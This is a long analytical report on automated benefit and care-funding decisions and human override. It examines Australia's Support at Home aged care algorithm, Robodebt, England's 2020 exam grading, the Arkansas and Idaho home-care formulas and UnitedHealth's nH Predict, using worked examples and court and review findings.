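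The data also had gaps. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria. Assessors also seldom used the cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. If the algorithm's weights depend on those scores, the department estimated some of those weights from far fewer than 22,000 people.

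According to Aged Care Guide, officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm itself before the launch. This is consistent with the department's statement about 22,000 live trials, because the pilot tested the questions and collected answers for building the algorithm. Testing the algorithm would have meant calculating levels for new people and checking whether they were right. The department also says more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

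The best way to check whether a level is right would be to assess many people, record the services they receive, and find out which services produce good results for which needs. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need.

An assessor who disputes a level has therefore met the person and is disagreeing with a formula based on other professionals' estimates. The studies that Meehl and his successors counted compared the predictions of formulas and professionals with a later fact, such as a student's grades. Nobody has published such a fact for Support at Home, so those studies can't show that the algorithm is more accurate than the assessors. It might be, because combining many estimates removes some of the inconsistency in each one. But if the professionals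 who made the estimates all tended to underestimate the needs of people with dementia, for example, the formula would underestimate them too.

The same article argues that the 11 clinical scales each have an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. They may not, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article also suggests that the algorithm may systematically give less funding than experts would. Someone could test this by asking clinicians to set levels for a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. This would measure how far the clinicians and the algorithm disagree, but showing which was right would require following up on the people's health and care.

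### How the override disappeared

When the department ran its pilot, it had not yet decided how much responsibility a human decision-maker would keep. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the assessors' override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the launch. Aged Care Guide reports that the government did not consult care providers or consumer advocates about the decision.

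The released emails show that officials were still working on the details in the last weeks before launch. On 14 October 2025 one of them sent a colleague "dot points on override", marked as highly important. The official explained that by law a delegate has to choose a funding level using criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe. Around 20 October officials were commenting on each other's example scenarios for guidance on the tool's results. Redactions hide most of what they wrote.

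On the eve of the launch, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared to phone the organisations that employ assessors. According to the talking points for these calls, a new edition of the assessment manual had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm. They could still do so to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care, but for ongoing home support they had to recommend the level the algorithm assigned. The talking points cited section 81-10 of the Rules, which in the department's view does not allow any other level.

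The software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise departures from the guidance with the assessor's employer, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. In its prepared answers, the department also said that assessors would have no special power to override the algorithm for Indigenous Australians, but should consider culturally appropriate tests during the assessment.

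Officials had expected assessors to object and had prepared answers. One question was how anyone can know that the algorithm will apply the correct outcome once assessors lose their clinical judgement. Officials cited the 22,000 assessments and promised that the department would monitor and update the algorithm. Another question was what happens if an assessor or delegate disagrees with the result. Officials answered that the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review within 28 days, but they gave the assessor no way to object.

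The critics include people who had worked with the government. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, objects to how the government uses it and said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because clinical assessors must give the algorithm's answer even when they disagree. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by MND Australia, the national body for motor neurone disease, mentions hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups. These groups object both to particular results and to assessors' inability to override them.

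### The government's case for a fixed rule

The department's main argument is fairness between applicants. If assessors can change the result, two people with the same needs may receive different funding because they met different assessors. The department also points out that money for aged care is limited and many people are waiting, so an assessor, who sees only the person in the interview, may delay help for somebody else by raising that person's level.

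Grove and Meehl suspected that many overrides come from inconsistency, which gives this argument some support. Even the critical Hindustan Times article says that experts using well-developed tools can disagree. An unlimited power to override would bring back some of that variation.

Aged care minister Sam Rae has also argued that the old system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly, which Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* accepts may well be true. How much this supports the algorithm depends on how officials identified the incorrect allocations. If they compared people's funding with the care they turned out to need, the figure is strong evidence against the old system, though it still doesn't show that the new one gives people the right amounts. The argument is circular if they used the new algorithm's allocations as the standard.

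Consistency is also a limited defence, since a formula that leaves out a particular kind of need will underfund everybody who has it. The result still depends on human judgement, because an assessor decides how to record each answer, and two assessors who describe the same person differently may produce different levels. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens both the case for the algorithm and the case for letting assessors override it, as unqualified assessors may give the algorithm poor information and are also less reliable judges of when it is wrong.

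Removing the override could make the answers less reliable. An assessor who can't correct a result but knows roughly how the scoring works may be tempted to record needs as more severe than they are. Publishing the scoring rules, which the Ombudsman wants for good reasons, would make this easier. If assessors could override a result by giving a written reason, their disagreement would be on record, and the department could learn which facts the questionnaire misses.

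### What the review figures show

About 800 people had asked for a formal review of their assessment by late March 2026. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, also reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy. Removing the override would probably lead to a rise like this even if the algorithm made no more mistakes than assessors used to. Assessors could previously correct a result before it became a decision, but now the older person has to ask for a review.

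Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed the decision in 24% of all requests, or 59% of those in which they either affirmed or changed it.

| Requests counted | Number | Share in which the decision changed |
|---|---|---|
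| Those in which reviewers affirmed or changed the decision | 224 | 59% |
| The same, plus withdrawn requests | 439 | 30% |
| All four groups | 541 | 24% |

The 59% reversal rate covers only the requests that reviewers decided. It suggests that many people who pursued a review had good grounds, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so 132 changed decisions are probably a tiny fraction of all results. Some people with good cases may not have known what to challenge, since applicants often don't learn the specific reasons for their level.

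The withdrawn requests are just as hard to interpret. Some applicants may have given up because the process is stressful, while others may have accepted an explanation or obtained a new assessment. The applicants without standing could include relatives who had never registered as supporters, regardless of whether the older person had a good case.

A changed decision also doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the formula. Suppose an assessor records that a woman can shower alone when she can't, and the algorithm gives her level 3. A reviewer corrects the answer, and the algorithm gives her level 4. The first decision was wrong, but the formula worked as intended. The formula is at fault if every answer is accurate and level 3 still leaves her without enough help. A reviewer who has to follow the same Rules may then be unable to help her. Reviews could therefore correct many mistakes by assessors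 but hardly any by the algorithm.

The department has favoured the first explanation. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that when complaints about "cruel" and "inhumane" results reached the national news, the department attributed wrong results to the information assessors had entered. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". The count of 132 can't settle this disagreement. The department would have to report how many reviews changed an answer in the questionnaire, and how many found the answers accurate but the level unsuitable.

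### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman's office began its investigation in April 2026, and people immediately criticised its scope. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining complaints about the assessment system but not directly investigating the algorithm. Clare Sullivan, the chief executive of MND Australia, warned that focusing on complaints could miss the central issue. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners, by contrast, welcomed the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

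Anderson's 104-page report confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithm's decision. The department was therefore following rules that required it to use the algorithm, unlike the DOGE officials who cancelled humanities grants without legal power to do so. Anderson criticised how the department had created, explained and supervised those rules.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson found the department had not understood "key components of the legal framework" it had created, and perhaps still did not. In talking points a year earlier, the department had assured assessors' employers that the limits on overrides rested on "clear legal guidance". Anderson also found that the department's public statements about trials and consultation gave the impression that these concerned the current model. In his view,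 there had been no meaningful consultation on that model.

He also found that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality requirements in their contracts, and that it made too little use of complaints to detect problems. It had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was for ways to have decisions reviewed, plain explanations and public access to algorithms, and the other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

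Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This is a serious criticism because consistency is the department's main reason for the fixed rule. But the finding is about whether people have grounds for confidence in the system, which could be accurate even if its operators haven't shown that it is. Orange City Life also reports that Anderson found many of the algorithm's outcomes inappropriate. His office did not test clinical accuracy, so an error rate can't be drawn from that judgement. His report recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

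The most important of the ombudsman's ten recommendations was to change the law so that a delegate could substitute another decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The ombudsman can't order changes, and the department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The health minister, Mark Butler, and Rae conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

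### The override bill and the government's alternatives

By the time Anderson reported, the Senate had voted to restore the override. In June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill. According to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026), the bill would let assessors vary a result when, in their clinical judgement, the tool is wrong. It would also require notices to older people to explain how the assessor used the tool, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment.

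The bill passed the Senate although the governing Labor party opposed it. Rae then promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In July the government announced a procedure that lets assessors refer a result to the department if they consider it wrong. This gave assessors their first official way since the launch to disagree with a funding level. The department still makes the decision, and Anderson doubted that the procedure was enough.

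On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

These proposals differ in how much they trust the assessor. Ruston's bill would let the assessor's judgement prevail from the start, so the older person wouldn't have to wait for an appeal, but it would also allow the inconsistent overrides that Grove and Meehl warned about. The government's routes keep most results uniform and may catch the clearest mistakes, but they depend on an assessor or older person pursuing the matter and on officials recognising an exceptional case. Nobody can say which arrangement would produce more correct decisions without knowing how often assessors are right when they disagree with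 the algorithm. The independent review could estimate this by comparing a sample of disputed results with what later happened to the people assessed.

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee began examining Support at Home on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme launched, according to the committee's page *Support at Home Program*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool among the features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline" in older people. The list also includes long waits, co-payments and higher prices, so the submission doesn't show how much harm comes from the algorithm.

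In late November 2026 the committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms and a review of what older people pay towards their services. Cedar News covered the report on 26 November in *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). To become law, the override bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaigner accuses the government of blocking the bill there.

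## Finished disputes: welfare debts, exam grades and home care hours

Critics compare Australia's aged care algorithm to Robodebt, the automated welfare debt scheme that ended in 2019. A royal commission has since made thousands of internal documents about Robodebt public. England's 2020 exam-grading formula was dropped four days after its results came out. A lawsuit over home care hours in Arkansas ended in 2019, but a similar dispute in Idaho, which began in 2012, is still going on. The judge who rejected Idaho's formula in 2016 held the state's welfare department in contempt in 2025 for failing to replace the formula.

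### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked past payments against income figures from the tax office, which covered longer periods. It divided each figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), if the two didn't match, the person had to explain the difference, and anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the department could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

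This was a rule-based algorithm simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rates were more complicated.) Two women each earn A$26,000 in a year and claim the full benefit for the last 13 fortnights, reporting no income. One works until she loses her job halfway through the year, while the other works all year and hides her earnings.

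| | Lost her job after six months | Worked all year and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight before claiming | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

Averaging treats both women as earning A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle each to A$200 instead of A$600. This is correct only for the second woman, but the yearly total can't distinguish them. The calculation was therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to ask about their income, but it couldn't prove that anyone owed money. Only payslips or bank records could do that, and because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, some people needed records that were several years old.

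### Warnings that officials ignored

Experts inside the government objected before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that the law required using actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser warned at the same time that averaging income didn't comply with the legislation and could produce incorrect debts. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

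Within two weeks, officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that left out the warning. It didn't mention averaging, and it stated that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The royal commission later found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier advice and didn't ask why it had changed. Morrison had said that his approach was to set the policy and rely on the public service for advice and implementation.

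People who challenged their debts often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it on everyone else. An Ombudsman's investigation didn't stop Robodebt either, and the royal commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced the Ombudsman's report. The commission concluded that by early 2017 it had become clear that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

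The scheme continued for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million.

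### Compensation, and what people really owed

The royal commission reported in July 2023. Its summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. The A$1.763 billion total of unlawful debts includes some money that people did owe. The latest settlement has a category for people whose debts officials later recalculated without averaging and found to be at least as large as the sum already collected. Like the second woman in the table, some of them had received too much, but the department still had no right to demand repayment on the evidence it used.

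The affected people first settled their class action in 2021. The government paid A$112 million and agreed to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. News reports give a much larger figure. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) puts the 2021 settlement at more than A$1.8 billion, roughly the sum of the A$112 million and the value of the unlawful debts.

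The royal commission then uncovered documents that supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. Claimants must prove that officials knew, or recklessly disregarded, that they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm. Two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation plus up to A$73.5 million in costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Because both sides settled, no court has ruled on whether the officials committed misfeasance.

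### England's exam grades: a quota for each school

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which students in England usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose applicants. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. It used the rankings but replaced most of the teachers' grades with the results of a statistical model. In almost every case where a grade changed, the model's result replaced the judgment of a professional who had taught the student.

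Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the model worked. For each school and subject, it calculated the percentage of students who should get each grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the school's predicted percentage at that grade or better in 2020.
- *c* is the percentage of its students who reached that grade in the previous three years.
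- *q* is the percentage of its 2020 students who would reach the grade if they did as well as students across the country with similar results at 16.
- *p* is the same national prediction for the school's earlier students.
- *r* is the share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find, in 2020 or in the previous years, whichever is lower.

To calculate *p* and *q*, Ofqual sorted past students across the country into ten bands by their average score in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and counted the A-level grades in each band. In its example subject, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 44.8% of the next band. If a school's 2020 students had better GCSE results than its earlier ones, *q* was higher than *p* and the school got more high grades.

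If Ofqual can match 80% of the students in a class of 20 to their GCSE results, *r* is 0.8. At grade A, the formula gives 20 + 0.8 × (30 − 25) = 24%, or 4.8 students, which rounds to 5.

| Grade or better | *c* | *p* | *q* | *P* | Students, by the formula | Students, by their teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 24% | 5 | 8 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 55% | 54% | 11 | 15 |
| C | 80% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 17 | 19 |
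| D | 95% | 92% | 92% | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The top five students in the teacher's ranking get an A. The next three, whom the teacher also gave an A, get a B. In all, half the class drops a grade. A further step compared students nationally and could move those near a grade boundary up or down. Without that adjustment, the sixth student could not get an A, because her coursework and mock exams counted only through her rank. If nobody at a school had earned an A in three years and the new class had similar GCSE results, the formula predicted no As, even if one student was outstanding. Her teacher might have known she was, as in Meehl's broken leg example, but could not enter that knowledge into the model.

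Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had few students in a subject, because it thought no statistical model could reliably predict results for very small groups. Teachers' grades tended to be higher than the formula's, so students in small classes were more likely to benefit.

### Why Ofqual didn't trust the teachers' grades

Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the grades. If it had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or better from 51.1% to 65%. Ofqual had never seen such a large rise in one year. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so a student with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good student elsewhere.

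Teachers can award too many As overall even when they all follow the instructions exactly. If 100 students each have a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B, the most likely grade for each is an A, so their teachers award 100 As, although exams would produce about 60.

Correcting the total can still make individual grades less accurate. The formula might give As to the 60 students whom teachers rank highest and Bs to the other 40. If the ranking is no better than chance, about 36 of the As and 16 of the Bs will be right, for a total of 52 correct grades. Giving everyone an A would get about 60 right. If the ranking is perfect, the formula gets all 100 right. The formula is therefore more accurate than the teachers' grades only if teachers can rank students of similar ability well enough.

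Ofqual tested 11 versions of its approach by predicting the 2019 results from earlier data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. But teachers hadn't ranked students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks instead. The test therefore assumed perfect rankings and couldn't show how errors in teachers' rankings would affect the results. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures depended on correct rankings. Those figures also counted predictions that were wrong by one grade, and a grade one too low can lose a student a university place.

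### Four days in August

Ofqual published its report on 13 August 2020, the day A-level students received their results. According to the report, 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it, and the share of A-level grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019. Students protested, and the authorities gave in. They decided on 17 August to award the teachers' grades, according to a notice later added to Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students whose calculated grade was higher than the teacher's received the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The national results were therefore at least as high as the teachers' grades that Ofqual had considered implausible.

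The reversal favoured the teachers, but it came without new evidence that their grades were accurate. Nobody took the exams, so there are no results to check the teachers' grades or the formula's against. Ofqual had noted that it couldn't properly test methods that relied more on teachers' grades, because it had no comparable grades from earlier years. The large rise in grades suggests that teachers were too generous overall, but it doesn't show which students they overrated. A student whom the formula moved from an A to a B may well have deserved the A, even if teachers across the country gave too many As.

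### Arkansas: the agency that skipped a step

Home care programmes pay someone to help disabled people with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing, and a small change in hours can determine whether a person can live at home. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set these hours in ARChoices, a programme for about 8,800 people under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Until then, nurses had assessed how much help each person needed. The new system, called Resource Utilization Groups, used fixed rules to sort people into groups by their assessment answers.

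Bradley Ledgerwood and six others whose hours had fallen sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of a 2017 ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of help a week to about 23. It doesn't by itself show who was right, since the nurses may have been generous or the algorithm may have missed real needs. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs because they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

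The plaintiffs won on procedural grounds. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not given adequate public notice before adopting the algorithm, and barred it from using the method until it had properly adopted a rule, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). The department responded with an emergency rule. A week after the first ruling, Griffen again ordered it to stop and told its lawyers to explain why it shouldn't be held in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The state Supreme Court later reversed his contempt finding because the emergency rule hadn't broken the express terms of his order, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

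By then the department had gone through the proper procedure. A new rule took effect on 1 October 2018, less than five months after Griffen's first ruling, and he lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's remaining appeal because there was nothing left to decide. Griffen had ruled on how the department adopted the algorithm, so his reasoning would have applied even if the algorithm had given everyone the right hours.

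### Idaho: a formula built from bad data

In Idaho the judge did examine the formula. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities each had a yearly budget under a Medicaid programme that helps them live outside institutions. An assessor visited each person and recorded their needs on a form, but didn't decide what meeting those needs should cost. Software calculated that from the answers, starting with a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each one. In one woman's case it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

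In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula's weights, variables and starting sum, and many people's budgets fell. Courthouse News reported that the starting sum had dropped from $54,965, a cut of 55%. The additions for each need had changed too, so budgets didn't necessarily fall by as much. The department's notices gave people their new budget without explaining why it was lower. When people asked for the formula, the department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the notices were inadequate.

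The lawsuit also revealed how the department had built its statistical model. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. That left only 733 usable records, 21% of the original number.

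The department argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. But a large sample helps only if the missing records resemble the remaining ones, and the department's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented. Judge B. Lynn Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones.

Department staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of people, or about 360 to 540 adults. The department pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have too little. The department knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were too low.

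For a time, people could ask staff to reconsider their budget, and staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. As with the Australian aged care reviews, this rate is weak evidence about the budgets of people who never asked, but it is evidence that the department's own reviewers often disagreed with the formula. The department abolished this form of review anyway. In the appeals that remained, people had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a term that neither the law nor the department defined. They also couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Without the booklet, they couldn't prove that the assessor had made a scoring mistake, even though a mistake of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

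Winmill ruled that the formula and the appeals process both violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away someone's property, which here included their benefits. To decide whether a process is fair, a judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the cost of better safeguards. The formula's accuracy therefore mattered to the result, unlike in the humanities grants case. Winmill found the formula so unreliable that it took benefits away arbitrarily. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, and he told the two sides to work out a plan together.

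### Nine years without a replacement

In January 2017 Winmill approved a settlement under which Idaho would develop a new formula, with a goal of finishing within two years. The department missed that goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. According to an account in the records of the Idaho Legislature (2026), the department was on course to meet the court deadline until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring.

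The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes two main obstacles to replacing the old assessment. Federal officials wanted the old and new assessments to run side by side while Idaho was receiving extra pandemic funding, and the department decided on its own to wait rather than run both. The new assessment's publisher also refused to let participants see the user's manual. When Winmill ruled for the participants on that point, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

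Winmill accepted that the department had made serious efforts and called whether it had done enough "a close call". He found the department in contempt on 31 March 2025 because it hadn't taken every reasonable step, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The old formula was still in use, although the settlement lets people keep their earlier budget if it was higher. In November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho said the state had not yet introduced a fair new system. A court-appointed expert is now helping the two sides choose one.

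### What ended the disputes, and what anyone measured

| System | What stopped it or led a judge to reject it | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, a fixed rule | Debts based only on averaging were unlawful | Officials recalculated some debts from other evidence |
| English exam grades, a statistical model | Public protest | A test on 2019 results that assumed perfect rankings |
| Arkansas care hours, fixed rules | The department had not given proper public notice | None in the court rulings |
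| Idaho care budgets, a statistical model | Unreliable budgets and unfair appeals | Staff estimates that 10–15% of budgets were too low |

The reason a system fails affects what an institution can do next. Arkansas only had to repeat the procedure for publishing a rule, so it could lawfully return to setting hours by formula within months. Australia would have needed a new law to keep averaging income, and even that wouldn't have made the debts correct. Idaho had to produce a formula that worked, which proved much harder.

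Robodebt is the only one of these disputes in which the experts were provably right about the method itself, because arithmetic alone shows that averaging creates false debts. In Idaho the evidence strongly favours the people who challenged the formula, but nobody compared the budgets with what each person turned out to need. A programme manager testified that the department had always intended to test the formula regularly, but had stopped on legal advice while the case was in court.

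## Appeals data and lawsuits: insurers' predictions against treating doctors

In November 2023 two families sued UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, over a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying near the predicted date even when the patients' doctors wanted care to continue. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure that news reports and social media posts still repeat. That figure comes from appeals and doesn't measure how often nH Predict's predictions were wrong.

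The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65. Traditional Medicare pays for their care directly, while under Medicare Advantage the government pays a private insurer to cover them. About half of people on Medicare have one of these private plans. The insurer often requires prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get its approval before treating the patient.

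An insurer can refuse to pay for a nursing facility stay before it begins, or approve the stay and stop paying partway through. Most of the patients' stories in the lawsuit are about stays that UnitedHealth stopped paying for partway through, but the best official data cover refusals made before admission.

### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, in 2020. The tool is a statistical model, not a language model. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to predict the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date.

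A comparison with earlier patients can show how long similar people stayed, but not how long they needed to stay. According to Futurism, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Suppose 100 earlier patients all needed 20 days of care, but only 60 stayed that long and the other 40 left after 10 days because their insurers stopped paying. A model that correctly predicted the average stay of 16 days would give every similar patient four days too few. If an insurer then ended similar patients' stays at 16 days and added those stays to the database, the average would remain 16 days and the model would keep predicting too little care.

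Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated how naviHealth's staff used the predictions. They described a patient named Walter, whose stay the algorithm had predicted would last 16.6 days. Her insurer, a different company, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough to lose coverage.

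STAT also obtained documents showing that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to the AI Incident Database. One said the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

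A 1% target leaves little room for differences between patients. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. If the target applies to the total, her patients can stay a combined 3.4 days longer than predicted. A single patient who needs another week would put her over the limit unless others went home earlier than predicted.

UnitedHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Its Optum division, which includes naviHealth, says that qualified physicians decide whether care is medically necessary, and that naviHealth shares the predictions with caregivers to help them plan a patient's recovery. Optum's statement and STAT's account could both be true, because a physician can sign every denial and still follow the prediction almost every time. The company's records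 could show how often its physicians approved stays well beyond the predicted date.

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An insurer may consult a prediction, but it can't use one in place of that evidence.

### The patients' stories

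The case takes its name from Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent a month without physical activity while the fractures healed. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His physiotherapist had recorded "Paralysis/Weakness" in notes that his family alleges UnitedHealth didn't review. The company rejected an appeal, replying that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

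UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the dates of coverage but denies the allegation about the notes. The complaint's account of Lokken's stay doesn't include his predicted discharge date. The plaintiffs say that when patients and doctors ask for nH Predict reports, employees refuse because the information is proprietary. The public therefore can't tell whether UnitedHealth stopped paying on the date the tool predicted.

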